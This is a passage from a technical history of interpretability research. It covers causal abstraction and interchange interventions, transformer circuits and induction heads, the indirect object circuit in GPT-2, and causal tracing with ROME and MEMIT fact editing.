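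A probe would not settle the question either. Geiger and colleagues describe an adding network in which one unit computes the sum of the first two numbers but has an output weight of zero. A probe reads the sum from this unit perfectly, but patching the unit leaves the answer at 6.

Geiger, Richardson and Potts tried their test on BERT and natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. They built a dataset of 2,678 sentence pairs that differ in one noun. For example, "The three children are not holding plants" implies "The three children are not holding flowers". Without "not", the implication runs the other way. A short algorithm solves the whole dataset by working out which noun is more general, storing this relation in a variable, and reversing it if the sentences contain "not".

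After standard training, BERT was right on 94.4% of the pairs without "not" but only 2.2% of those with it, as if it ignored negation. Further training on some of the negated pairs raised its accuracy to 90.0% on negated pairs whose nouns were absent from the negated training pairs. This left open whether BERT had learned the algorithm.

The researchers considered 36 sites, one at each of BERT's 12 layers for each of three tokens, the two nouns and a marker that opens the input. Linear probes found the relation between the nouns at 34 of the sites, with good selectivity, so probing hardly narrowed the search. After trial swaps at all 36, the team chose the layer 3 site for the second sentence's noun. They then ran about 7 million swaps there, one for every ordered pair of examples, and looked for sets of examples in which every swap had the effect the algorithm predicted.

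A site that has no effect on BERT's output could pass this test on a set of examples that all share the same relation, because no swap between them should change the answer. The team therefore checked that many swaps in each set changed the answer. The largest set had 98 examples, followed by sets of 63, 47 and 37. If swaps had random effects, the expected number of such sets with more than 20 examples would be below 10⁻⁸.

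Geiger, Richardson and Potts concluded that BERT at least partly implements the algorithm. The sets of examples are far too large to have arisen by chance, but together they cover at most 9% of the dataset. The true figure may be higher, because the search was not exhaustive, BERT may store the relation at different sites for different sentences, and one failed swap is enough to keep two examples out of the same set. But the largest set includes only 13 of the dataset's 69 more specific nouns, and these are related in meaning. BERT may therefore have a representation that works for certain families of nouns rather than a single variable that works for all of them.

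### Causal abstraction

Geiger, Richardson and Potts acknowledged that their method had no formal basis yet. The 2021 paper took its formal basis from Beckers and Halpern's *Abstracting Causal Models* (2018), which examines when a simple causal model faithfully summarizes a more detailed one. A short survey, *Causal Abstraction in Model Interpretability* (2024), traces the groundwork to a 2017 paper on when two causal models are consistent with each other.

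In this theory, a causal model is a set of variables, each with an equation that gives its value in terms of the others. An intervention fixes some variables at chosen values and leaves the equations for the rest unchanged. The adding algorithm is a causal model, and so is a neural network, with its activations as the variables.

To compare a detailed model L with a high-level model H, the researcher specifies a map τ that translates states of L into states of H. The map also pairs each permitted intervention i on L with an intervention ω(i) on H. H is an abstraction of L if, for every such i,

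τ(i(L)) = ω(i)(H)

Intervening on the network and then translating the result must give the same answer as translating the intervention and then applying it to the algorithm. The definition also requires τ and ω to cover all of H, so that every state of the algorithm and every permitted intervention on it has a counterpart in the network.

Geiger and colleagues use a fairly simple version called constructive abstraction. Each variable in the algorithm gets a separate group of neurons, and some neurons may belong to no group. The algorithm can have far fewer causal links than the network. In the adding network, the site for the first sum may receive input from all three numbers and even correlate with the third. The algorithm can still correctly represent that site as the sum of the first two if the rest of the network responds to it as that sum.

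With single-digit numbers there are 1,000 possible inputs and a million ordered pairs. If the patched network gives the predicted output for every pair, at both the site for the first sum and the site for the third number, the algorithm is an abstraction of the network. No one expects a real language model to pass so completely, so researchers need a measure of partial success. The usual one is interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), the share of interventions after which the network and the high-level model give the same output:

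IIA = number of interventions with matching outputs / number of interventions tested

The group at Stanford AI Lab, in a blog post introducing the method, presents interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) as stricter than ordinary accuracy because a network can answer every normal input correctly and still fail on patched ones. In *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks*, Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2021) went further and trained networks to match a chosen algorithm under interchange interventions.

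An IIA score means little without a baseline, because a network's output can match the prediction even if the patched site has no effect on it. This happens whenever the patch should make no difference, which is 6.7% of cases in the adding example. In the dataset of plants and flowers it would be about half, because the relation between the nouns has only two possible values. The 2021 paper avoids this by calculating success rates only from swaps that change the answer.

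That paper's main experiment used a harder inference task, with sentences such as "every baker eats no bread". A tree-shaped algorithm generates the correct answers by combining relations between words into relations between phrases, and then between whole sentences. BERT reached 88.5% accuracy on the task, and an LSTM reached 46.3%. Geiger and colleagues sampled 1,000 examples, ran a million swaps at each candidate site, and looked for the largest set of examples on which every swap matched the algorithm.

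For almost every intermediate step of the algorithm, they found a site in BERT that matched it on a substantial number of examples. The relation between the two object phrases matched best at layer 4, above the adjective in the first sentence's object. Probes detected the same relation at nearly every site, so the interventions were much more selective about location. For the LSTM, the sets of matching examples were much smaller than for BERT.

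BERT's training data included a separate labelled example for each pair of matching phrases in the tree, and without these examples its accuracy fell to 54.5%. Because BERT was trained on every intermediate step as a separate task, it is less surprising that some of those steps appear inside the network. Geiger and colleagues also tested each step on its own, so their results do not establish that BERT runs the whole tree at once. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) later developed the theory into a general foundation for mechanistic interpretability.

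### Importance and meaning

Mediation analysis and interchange interventions can use the same patch, but researchers use the result to measure how much a component matters in mediation analysis and to test what it represents in causal abstraction. In the adding network, patching a site with its value from (4, 5, 7) changes the answer from 6 to either 12 or 13. A mediation study would record an effect of 6 or 7 and conclude in either case that the site is important. In a test of whether the site holds the sum of the first two numbers, an answer of 12 is consistent with the hypothesis and 13 contradicts it.

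Geiger and colleagues similarly argue that attribution methods, which score each component by its contribution to the output, can give the same score to components that compute different things. For example, a network that adds four numbers might have one unit for the sum of the first two and another for the sum of the last two. On the input (3, 4, 5, 2), both units hold 7 and get the same score.

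Mediation has the practical advantage of needing no prior theory of what a component does. Vig and colleagues could rank thousands of neurons with one pair of prompts per example. An interchange intervention requires an algorithm and a proposed site for each variable, and a large model has an enormous number of possible sites. The Stanford group used probes and attribution scores to narrow the choice, so probing remained useful as a first step. Their post also describes mediation as a special case of causal abstraction in which the high-level model is a three-variable chain from input to mediator to output. But such a model includes no claim about what the mediator represents unless the researcher adds one.

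Vig and colleagues discuss Giulianelli's experiment and amnesic probing as earlier causal approaches, and Geiger, Richardson and Potts cite both Giulianelli and Vig. The 2021 paper on causal abstraction came out more than a year after *Zoom In* but cites none of the circuits articles. The Stanford group cites them in a later post and proposes causal abstraction as a way to test the claim that networks consist of meaningful features connected by weights.

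## Circuits research moves to language models (2021–2022)

In December 2021, about a year after the Stanford group first swapped activations in BERT, the circuits researchers at Anthropic published their first analysis of language models, *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021). They studied transformers much smaller than BERT, with at most two layers and no feed-forward networks. They left these networks out because they had made little progress in understanding them, and called this a major weakness of the work. The resulting models were simple enough to write out as a sum of separate terms.

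### The residual stream as a sum

In a model made only of heads, the final value of the residual stream is the embedding of the current token plus whatever the heads have added. The logits are then a sum too, with W_U as the fixed matrix that converts the stream into logits:

logits = W_U × embedding + W_U × output of head 1 + W_U × output of head 2 + …

This leaves out layer normalisation, a rescaling step that Elhage and colleagues mostly absorb into the weights. The logit lens, which they credit to nostalgebraist, relies on the same property of the stream. But the lens shows only the running total at each layer, while they wanted to know what each component had contributed to it.

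With no layers, only the first term remains, and the model can at best learn which tokens tend to follow which, such as "Obama" after "Barack". Each attention head adds a term that researchers can study separately.

The stream carries everything forward, so a component can also read what any earlier component wrote, even many layers before. Multiplying the earlier component's output weights by the later component's input weights gives a single matrix, which Elhage and colleagues call virtual weights. These play the same role as the grid of weights between two curve detectors in the image model, although the transformer has no such direct connection between the two components.

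### Where a head attends and what it copies

A head computes three vectors from the residual stream x at each position: a query, a key and a value. It compares the query at the current position with the keys at all positions so far to decide how much to attend to each, and then adds up the values in those proportions. Elhage and colleagues rearranged the standard equations to separate these two jobs. For a head at position i,

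attention to position j: Aᵢⱼ = softmax over j of (xᵢᵀ W_Qᵀ W_K xⱼ)

output at position i = Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ W_O W_V xⱼ

An attention head's query and key weights, W_Q and W_K, appear only as a product, called the QK circuit, which determines where the head attends. Its value and output weights, W_V and W_O, also appear only as a product, the OV circuit, which determines what the head writes when it attends to a token. If a researcher records the attention proportions and holds them fixed, the logits of an attention-only model become a linear function of the tokens.

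This lets researchers read a one-layer model's behaviour directly from its weights. Each head implements a large set of rules about three tokens. One such rule raises the probability of "mind" if the current token is "in" and "keep" appeared earlier. Elhage and colleagues call these rules skip-trigrams. For a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, the full OV table for one head has about 2.5 billion entries, so they looked at the largest entries and used summary statistics for the rest. By one statistic, 10 of the 12 heads in their one-layer model mostly copied, raising the probability of whatever token they attended to.

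The separation between the QK and OV circuits also predicts mistakes. If one head raises the probability of both "keep in mind" and "keep at bay", it must also raise the probability of "keep in bay" and "keep at mind", because its QK circuit attends to "keep" from either "in" or "at" and its OV circuit then promotes both "mind" and "bay". Elhage and colleagues often found such errors in the weights. They did not measure how much the errors hurt the model's performance, but the example shows that reading the weights can reveal a fault that describing the head's attention would miss.

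### Composition and the induction head

With two layers, a head can use an earlier head's output. Elhage and colleagues distinguish three ways this can happen. In Q-composition, the earlier head's output affects the later head's queries, and in K-composition it affects the keys. Both change where the later head attends. In V-composition, it affects the values, so the later head passes on information that the earlier one has already moved.

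They found that their two-layer model used composition mainly to build what they named induction heads. These heads continue a pattern that has already appeared in the text. After A B … A, they predict B. Take "Mrs Dursley … Mrs", treating each word as one token:

1. At "Dursley", a head in the first layer attends to the previous token and writes information about "Mrs" into the residual stream. This is a previous-token head.
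2. At the second "Mrs", the induction head in the second layer forms a query from the current token. Its key weights read the part of the stream where the first head wrote, so the key at "Dursley" effectively says that the preceding token was "Mrs". The query and key match, and the head attends to "Dursley".
3. The head's OV circuit copies the token it attends to, which raises the logit for "Dursley".

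The second step is K-composition. A one-layer model cannot do this, because its attention to "Dursley" can depend only on "Dursley" and the current token, not on the token before "Dursley". The rule works for any A and B, so the head does not rely on a memorised list of word pairs. Elhage and colleagues confirmed this with sequences of random tokens repeated several times, where knowledge of language does not help. The heads still attended to the token that had followed the current token in the previous repetition.

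They also checked the explanation against the weights. If the explanation is right, the QK circuit, combined with the previous-token head, should match a token with itself, and the OV circuit should copy. Both matrices should then have mostly positive eigenvalues, and they did for all the induction heads.

Because of a bug in their software, their original diagram showed K-composition with a single first-layer head and no other significant composition. The corrected diagram showed that two of the induction heads also read from a head that attends to the last several tokens. The circuit was more complex than they had first reported, but its basic mechanism was the same.

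The paper also reports an intervention to check that V-composition was unimportant even in total. The researchers ran the model once and saved its attention patterns. They then ran it again with those patterns fixed, recording each head's output and replacing it with zeros. On each later run they substituted the outputs recorded on the previous run, which restored the effects of progressively longer chains of heads. Chains of two heads made little difference to the loss, the model's average prediction error. Replacing activations with values from an earlier run resembles activation patching, but all the runs use the same text, so the method measures how much a set of paths matters and not what information they carry.

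### Do induction heads explain in-context learning?

Language models predict later tokens in a text better than earlier ones, because they have more to go on. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, call this in-context learning and measure it as

in-context learning = loss at the 50th token − loss at the 500th token

Many researchers use "in-context learning" more narrowly, for a model's ability to pick up a task from a few examples in its prompt. Olsson and colleagues proposed that induction heads account for most of the broader effect in transformers of every size. They define an induction head as one that, on a repeated sequence of random tokens, attends to the token that followed the current token's earlier occurrence and raises that token's logit.

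They examined 34 models, saved at intervals during training. The small models had one to six layers, with or without feed-forward networks, and the large ones had up to 13 billion parameters. The researchers presented six arguments and graded each themselves. The table shows how they graded the arguments for the weaker of their two claims, that induction heads contribute at least something to in-context learning.

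| Argument | Small, heads only | Small, with feed-forward networks | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both appear at the same point in training | Medium, correlational | Medium, correlational | Medium, correlational |
| A change of architecture shifts both | Medium, interventional | Medium, interventional | Weak, interventional |
| Ablating the heads reduces in-context learning | Strong, causal | Strong, causal | Not tested |
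| Some of the heads also do more abstract tasks | – | – | Plausibility |
| The mechanism should produce it | Strong, mechanistic | Strong, mechanistic | Medium, mechanistic |
| Small and large models look alike | – | – | Analogy |

"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" rates its overall evidence that induction heads account for most in-context learning as strong and causal for small attention-only models, medium and causal for small models with feed-forward networks, and medium and correlational for large models.

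In every model with more than one layer, in-context learning rose from less than 0.15 nats to about 0.4 between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens, and induction heads formed in the same period. A difference of 0.4 nats means that the model gives the correct token, on a geometric average, about 1.5 times as much probability at position 500 as at position 50. But something else that formed at the same time could explain the increase. Olsson and colleagues suggest that models may learn at this point to compose heads in general, which would produce both induction heads and other mechanisms. They also had only about 15 snapshots of each large model, so the timing is less precise for those models.

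To go beyond correlation, Olsson et al. (2022) changed the architecture so that each key could mix in the key of the previous token, which lets a single layer form an induction head. One-layer models then developed in-context learning, which they had not done before, and two-layer models developed it earlier in training. The experiment shows that easy access to the previous token is enough to produce the jump in in-context learning. It doesn't show that large models get most of their in-context learning this way, and it covered only models with one or two layers.

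In the most direct test, Olsson and colleagues set the output of one head at a time to zero while keeping the attention patterns of later heads fixed. In small models without feed-forward networks, almost all in-context learning came from the induction heads. But a previous-token head matters because it affects where the induction head attends, and fixing the patterns leaves that effect in place. The experiment therefore tests the final step of the circuit much better than the interaction between the two heads that the circuit depends on.

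Their measure also behaves oddly. Ablating most of the other heads appeared to increase in-context learning. They suspect that when ablation damages ordinary prediction, the model benefits more from context, so the difference in loss between early and late tokens grows even though the model has become worse. The score also settled at about 0.4 nats in nearly every model, from those with two layers to one with 13 billion parameters. Larger models predict better at every position, but they gain most of their advantage within the first ten tokens, which the measure excludes.

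For the largest model, Olsson and colleagues gave examples. One head that met the definition also attended to the matching word when the same text appeared in English, French and German. Another learned to label lines such as "January bird" by their pattern, putting about 65% of its attention on correct earlier cases. These heads may well perform a looser version of induction, in which A and B need only resemble their earlier counterparts. But the researchers could not trace how the heads did this, and a few chosen examples are weak evidence of how much in-context learning such heads account for.

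Even the basic induction behaviour can have more than one mechanism. In GPT-2, Olsson and colleagues saw evidence that an earlier head finds the previous copy of the current token and retrieves its position, and the induction head then attends to the position after it. This mechanism uses Q-composition instead of K-composition. *What Needs to Go Right for an Induction Head?* (2024) notes that relatively little was known about why models form several induction heads and how these heads depend on one another.

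Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research reported a stricter test in a comment published with the 2022 paper. In two-layer models Redwood had studied, he and his colleagues replaced each head's attention scores with the scores that the explanation predicted. They then measured how much this recovered of the difference in loss between the intact model and a model without the head. For the previous-token head, attending exactly to the previous token recovered 99%. For the induction head, the simple A B … A rule was a good but incomplete description, recovering about 65%, and a version that also matched the last two tokens recovered another 10%. Redwood later returned to induction heads with causal scrubbing.

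### What NLP researchers already knew

NLP researchers had studied attention heads for several years, mostly in BERT and in translation models. *What Does BERT Look At?* (Clark et al., BlackboxNLP 2019) found heads that attended to the previous or next token, and others that linked verbs to their objects or pronouns to the people they referred to. *Revealing the Dark Secrets of BERT* (Kovaleva et al., 2019) showed that the same few attention patterns recurred across many heads, and that disabling some heads could improve performance.

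Researchers had also ablated heads two years before Anthropic's paper. In *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?* (2019), Michel, Levy and Neubig removed heads from trained models and found that many made little difference. In *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, from the same year, Voita and colleagues trained an English–Russian translation model to do without as many heads as possible. After they pruned 38 of the 48 heads in its encoder, the model lost only 0.15 points of BLEU, a standard measure of translation quality. The heads that survived longest, a sign of their importance, tended to have recognisable roles, such as attending to a neighbouring word, following a grammatical relation or picking out rare words.

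NLP researchers also made earlier progress on feed-forward networks. In *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (2021), Geva and colleagues argued that each neuron works like an entry in a memory. Its input weights are a key that responds to certain patterns in the text, and its output weights are a value added to the residual stream when the key matches. They asked people to describe the texts that activated particular keys, and multiplied the values by the output matrix to see which next tokens they made more likely. Keys in lower layers tended to respond to surface patterns, and those in upper layers to meaning. Elhage and colleagues described the same calculation for a neuron's effect on the logits, but reported finding few neurons they could interpret.

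The main advance in the Anthropic work was its account of how heads interact. The earlier studies could establish that a model had a previous-token head and whether removing it hurt performance, but they did not explain what the rest of the model used it for. In an induction circuit, the previous-token head helps mainly by changing where another head attends, and this mechanism can be traced in the weights. Vig and colleagues had measured the joint effects of groups of heads in 2020, but had not traced which heads used the output of which others.

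Elhage and colleagues likewise write that they follow the lead of earlier papers on attention heads, and that the largest difference is their goal of a complete mechanistic account rather than a description of attention patterns. They trace attention visualisation to Llion Jones, credit Kobayashi and colleagues with weighting attention by the size of the vectors it moves, and direct readers to Rogers and colleagues' review of research on BERT. They also discuss the debate over whether attention weights explain a model's output. Their framework suggests that in attention-only models, the weights are fairly easy to interpret when a head acts alone but can mislead when heads compose.

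Elhage and colleagues claim little originality for the mathematics in "A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits". Dong and colleagues had already derived the same expansion into paths for a different purpose. Olsson and colleagues refer readers to the earlier paper's discussion of related work and also cite research on in-context learning, scaling laws, sudden changes during training and the similarity of features across networks. The research on similar features includes a study by Li and colleagues of neurons that recur when a model is retrained. Olsson and colleagues also note that other researchers already widely accepted that previous-token heads form in many language models.

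Neither paper devotes part of its related-work section to causal mediation or interchange interventions, the NLP methods closest to the experiments that circuits researchers soon adopted. Olsson and colleagues compare their ablations to gene-knockout experiments in biology.

### The indirect object circuit in GPT-2

Redwood Research combined the two lines of work. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, published in November 2022, Wang, Variengien and colleagues set out to explain a natural behaviour in GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers of 12 attention heads and was not built to be easy to understand. The behaviour was indirect object identification (IOI), the task of naming the person who has appeared only once. For example, after "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model predicts "Mary".

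They measured performance by the logit difference, the logit of the correct name minus the logit of the repeated name. This difference averaged 3.56 over a large set of generated sentences, which corresponds to odds of about 35 to 1 in favour of the correct name.

They used path patching to find the responsible heads, working backwards from the output. They replaced a head's output with its output on a sentence with different names, and let the change reach only a chosen destination, such as the logits or another head's queries. This revealed which heads affected the answer directly, and then which heads affected those. They described the method as a generalisation of how Vig and colleagues had applied causal mediation analysis to language models. They followed Anthropic's framework in describing the circuit in terms of queries, keys and the residual stream.

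The circuit has 26 heads in seven classes.

| Class | Heads | Role in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicate-token | 3 | At the second "John", attend to the first and signal a repeat |
| Previous-token | 2 | Record "John" at the word after the first "John" |
| Induction | 4 | At the second "John", find that record and also signal a repeat |
| S-inhibition | 4 | Carry the signal to the last word and steer attention away from "John" |
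| Name mover | 3 | At the last word, attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output |
| Negative name mover | 2 | Lower the logit of the name they attend to |
| Backup name mover | 8 | Copy the name when the ordinary name movers are missing |

"S" stands for the subject, here John. The S-inhibition heads use Q-composition to change the name movers' queries. The model therefore finds the names, rules out the repeated one and outputs the other. Induction heads also appear here, but they help detect the repeat rather than predict the next word, so a head's behaviour on repeated random tokens does not establish what it does in another context.

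Wang and colleagues then proposed three criteria for judging such an explanation. Let M be the whole model, C the circuit, and F(X) the average logit difference when only the heads in X work normally. To compute F(X), they replaced the output of each head outside X with its average over sentences of the same form that contain three unrelated names. This average keeps information about the sentence's form but not about which name was repeated.

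**Faithfulness** requires the circuit to perform like the model, so the gap between their logit differences, |F(M) − F(C)|, should be small. The gap was 0.46, and the circuit recovered 87% of the model's logit difference.

**Completeness** requires the circuit C and the full model M to perform similarly when the same components are removed from both. For every subset K of the circuit, |F(C without K) − F(M without K)| should be small. Suppose a model had two separate groups of heads, each able to solve the task alone. A circuit containing only the first group could be perfectly faithful, but if a researcher removed that group from both the circuit and the model, only the model would still solve the task.

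**Minimality** requires that, for each head v in the circuit, there is some subset K of the other heads such that removing v clearly changes the circuit's performance once K is removed. K is needed because a backup head may have no effect until the heads it stands in for are removed.

Faithfulness is not enough, because a circuit without the backup heads can match the model's normal performance but misrepresent what happens when the name movers are ablated. Backup heads also make ablation results harder to interpret, since a head can look unimportant when another takes over its function.

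The circuit did well on completeness when Wang and colleagues removed random subsets or whole classes of heads. But when they searched for the most damaging subsets, they found some for which the circuit and the model behaved very differently. They acknowledged that the explanation was therefore incomplete by their own criterion.

The circuit's scope is also narrower than readers might infer from the 87% figure. The researchers left every feed-forward network in place and did not try to explain what it computed. Because the averages preserve the form of the sentence, the circuit accounts for how GPT-2 chooses between the names, but not for how it predicts that a name should come next. Later researchers also questioned how much the faithfulness score depends on the choice of ablation.

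## Causal tracing and the editing of facts (2022–2023)

In February 2022, nine months before the indirect object study, Meng, Bau and colleagues at MIT, Northeastern University and the Technion used causal mediation to investigate where GPT-2 stores a fact, such as the location of the Space Needle (*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, 2022). They first looked for the fact by patching activations. They then changed the model's weights so that it put the Space Needle in Paris, and offered the success of such edits as evidence that they had found where the fact was stored.

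### Three runs of the model

Their search method, causal tracing, runs the model three times on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown".

1. In the clean run, the model processes the prompt normally and predicts "Seattle". The researchers save all its activations.
2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the embeddings of the subject, "The Space Needle". The model loses much of the information about what the prompt describes, so the probability of "Seattle" falls.
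3. In the restored run, they add the noise again but set one activation, at one token and one layer, to its clean value. The model computes everything downstream as usual.

If restoring one activation brings "Seattle" back, that activation carries information the model needs for the answer. With P as the probability of the correct answer in each run,

total effect = P(clean) − P(corrupted)

indirect effect = P(restored) − P(corrupted)

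Meng and colleagues traced 1,000 factual statements that GPT-2 XL, a 48-layer model, completed correctly. The noise lowered the average probability of the right answer from 27.0% to about 8.5%, a drop they report as an average total effect of 18.6 percentage points.

Large indirect effects appeared in the last layers at the prompt's final token and in the middle layers at the subject's last token. The first site was expected, because the model computes its prediction from there. At the second, the average indirect effect peaked at 8.7 percentage points, at layer 15. In an appendix, Meng and colleagues report an average probability of 15.0% after restoration at this site, which would be a rise of only about 6.5 points. On either figure, restoring a single vector recovered between a third and a half of the probability that the noise had removed.

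They then asked which components mattered at the early site. Restoring the output of a single feed-forward or attention layer had little effect, so they restored ten consecutive layers at a time. The average effect peaked at 6.6 points for feed-forward layers, but was only 1.6 points for attention layers at the subject's last token. They also restored a clean state in the residual stream while holding that token's feed-forward outputs at their corrupted values. States in the lowest layers lost their effect, while those in higher layers kept most of it. Holding attention fixed did not produce this pattern.

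They inferred from this that feed-forward networks in the middle layers take in a representation of the subject and add facts about it to the residual stream, and that attention heads in later layers then copy the relevant information to the end of the prompt. For the first step they cite Geva and colleagues on feed-forward layers as memories, and for the second they cite Elhage and colleagues on heads that copy information.

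Some prompts did not follow the average pattern. When GPT-2 XL named the developer of Windows Media Player, the decisive token was "Windows", and it seemed to rely mainly on the title "Madame" when naming the place where Madame de Montesson died. The method also needs strong noise. Meng and colleagues used noise with three times the standard deviation of the embeddings, and at a third of that strength the total effects were too small to trace reliably. Later work questioned whether noise is a good way to corrupt an input at all.

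### The debt to causal mediation

Meng and colleagues present tracing as an application of causal mediation analysis and cite both Vig's team and Pearl. Yonatan Belinkov co-wrote both the team's gender bias paper and this one. Meng and colleagues also use Pearl's indirect effect, where the clean subject corresponds to the drug in his example and the restored activation corresponds to the aspirin.

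The two teams nevertheless set up their experiments differently.

| | Vig and colleagues | Meng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Change to the input | Replace a word, such as "nurse" with "man" | Add noise to the subject |
| Run that receives the patch | The original prompt | The corrupted prompt |
| What they patch | Neurons and attention weights | The whole residual stream at one token and layer, or ten layers of feed-forward or attention outputs |
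| Measure of the effect | Proportional change in the ratio of two probabilities | Difference in the probability of one answer |

The plain difference is closer to Pearl's original definition than the ratio. The main novelty was patching every token and layer in turn, which maps where information about the subject travels. Vig's team had patched neurons only at the profession itself. Meng and colleagues did not report direct effects, which they had found noisy and uninformative.

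Later papers often treat "causal tracing", "activation patching" and "causal mediation analysis" as interchangeable. *Representation Shattering in Transformers* (2024) describes causal tracing as essentially causal mediation analysis, and *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (2025) treats activation patching and causal mediation analysis as the same technique. *The Kinetics of Reasoning* (2025) uses "causal tracing" for a method that replaces a token instead of adding noise, which differs little from other patching.

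### Writing a new fact into the weights

Causal tracing uses activations to show where information passes on a particular run. Meng and colleagues developed Rank-One Model Editing (ROME) to test whether the weights at that site store the fact.

A feed-forward network has two weight matrices. The first, followed by a non-linear function, turns the residual stream into a long vector k of neuron activations. The second, W, turns k into the output v = Wk, which the network adds to the stream. ROME treats W as a memory in which k is a key that identifies the subject and v is a value that holds facts about it. ROME's key consists of the activations of all the neurons, whereas Geva and colleagues had given each neuron its own key and value. Kohonen and Anderson each proposed the idea of a matrix as an associative memory in 1972, and Bau had already used it to edit networks that generate images.

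Let K hold the keys already in memory and V their values. To store a new pair (k, v), ROME looks for a matrix W′ that minimises

‖W′K − V‖ subject to W′k = v

The new key must retrieve exactly the new value, while the old keys should go on retrieving their old values as nearly as possible. The solution is

W′ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k)ᵀ, where Λ = (v − Wk) / ((C⁻¹k)ᵀk)

Here C = KKᵀ describes how the existing keys vary together. Nobody can list every key a model has learned, so Meng and colleagues estimate C by running the model on text from Wikipedia. The added term is the product of a column vector and a row vector, so it has rank one.

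When C is the identity matrix and k has length 1, the formula reduces to W′ = W + (v − Wk)kᵀ. Multiplying W′ by k gives v, as required, and multiplying it by a key at right angles to k gives the same output as W. In a real model, C⁻¹ shifts the change away from directions that many existing keys share.

To choose k, the researchers place the subject after 50 short random openings, record the neuron activations at the subject's last token, and average them. They then use gradient descent to find v, a vector that makes the model complete the prompt with "Paris" when used as the feed-forward output at that token. A penalty discourages changes to how the model continues "The Space Needle is a", so that it still describes the Space Needle as the same kind of thing.

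An edit could succeed on the exact prompt and fail on others, so Meng and colleagues built CounterFact, a dataset of 21,919 false statements with three tests. Efficacy is the share of edits after which the false answer is more probable than the true one. Generalisation is the share of rephrased prompts for which this also holds. Specificity is the share of prompts about similar subjects, such as other buildings in Seattle, for which the true answer is still more probable than the false one. The table gives their results, in per cent, for GPT-2 XL on 7,500 records.

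| Method | Efficacy | Generalisation | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 22.2 | 24.7 | 78.1 |
| Fine-tuning one layer | 100.0 | 87.9 | 40.4 |
| Fine-tuning with a limit on weight changes | 99.1 | 48.7 | 70.3 |
| MEND, a trained editing network | 99.1 | 65.4 | 37.9 |
| ROME | 100.0 | 96.4 | 75.4 |

Ordinary fine-tuning changed the answer for many neighbouring subjects, and limiting the weight changes made the edits too narrow. ROME largely avoided both problems. After an edit that changed Pierre Curie's field to medicine, the model credited him with the first vaccine. The edit did not affect its description of the physicist Robert Millikan, whom it wrongly called an astronomer both before and after. Fifteen volunteers found ROME's text more consistent with the new fact than text from the constrained fine-tuning, though somewhat less fluent.

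ROME edits a fact in only one direction, so an edit is much narrower than a change of belief in the ordinary sense. Changing "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" does not change "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle", which needs a second edit.

Meng and colleagues also tried edits at many tokens and layers. On average, edits worked best at the subject's last token, and generalisation peaked at layer 18, close to the site they had found by causal tracing. They took the match as evidence that they understood where and how the model stores facts.

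### From one fact to thousands

In October 2022, Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, introduced MEMIT, which can insert thousands of facts at once. ROME requires each new key to retrieve its value exactly. MEMIT instead minimises the total squared error over old and new facts, a difference that *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024) identifies as the main one between the two objectives. If the columns of K₁ are the new keys and R is the gap between the desired and current outputs, the change to one layer is

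ΔW = RK₁ᵀ(C + K₁K₁ᵀ)⁻¹

with C now scaled to set how strongly the method protects old facts.

MEMIT also spreads each edit over several layers. In GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, causal tracing suggested that layers 3 to 8 recall facts jointly. Meng and colleagues based the spreading on an idea from circuits research, citing Elhage's team, that every layer adds to a shared residual stream. If the layers' contributions add up, each can supply part of a new fact.

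After 10,000 edits to GPT-J, MEMIT scored 98.9% on efficacy, 88.6% on generalisation and 73.7% on specificity, down from 83.5% before editing. ROME scored about 50% on all three when it made the same edits one after another. MEMIT's advantage depends partly on making the edits together. When *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) applied both methods one fact at a time, the edits increasingly disturbed other facts and undid earlier edits, although MEMIT lost only about a third as many earlier edits as ROME.

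### Does tracing show where to edit?

ROME's evidence for a link between tracing and editing came from averages over many facts. Average tracing effects and average editing success peak in roughly the same layers, but they could do so even if tracing revealed nothing about any particular fact. Suppose tracing places one fact at layer 5 and another at layer 20. If a fact is easiest to rewrite where the model stores it, the first fact should be easier to edit at layer 5 and the second at layer 20.

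Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested this on 652 facts that GPT-J completed correctly. For each fact and layer, they restored the outputs of five neighbouring feed-forward layers and recorded the largest effect at any token, as a fraction of the total effect. They then used ROME to insert a false answer at each of nine layers, and scored each edit by how much of the possible increase in that answer's probability it achieved:

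rewrite score = (P after edit − P before edit) / (1 − P before edit)

The correlation between the tracing effect and the rewrite score was slightly negative (−0.13) at layer 6, ROME's default for GPT-J, and close to zero at most other layers. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance in rewrite scores, and adding the tracing effects raised this to 94.8%.

ROME's average score was above 96% at every layer tested except the last, so there was little variation at those layers for tracing to predict, and much of the 94.7% probably reflects how badly edits to the last layer went. But this can't fully explain the results, because Hase and colleagues found much the same when they measured generalisation or specificity, and when they used GPT-2 XL, a second dataset, or zeroing in place of noise. The pattern also held for MEMIT and for two kinds of fine-tuning.

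Another possible explanation is that inserting a false fact is the wrong kind of edit to compare with tracing. Hase and colleagues therefore tried four other edits. For the prompt "Autonomous University of Madrid, which is located in", for example, they trained the model to give the answer it had given under noise, to stop saying "Spain", to say "Spain" with more confidence, or to say "Spain" even when noise was added to the subject. The last edit has little practical use, but it most closely resembles tracing, and it produced the clearest relationship between tracing results and editing success. Even so, tracing explained only about 3% of the variance beyond what the choice of layer explained. For erasing a fact, tracing gave almost no information about which layer to edit.

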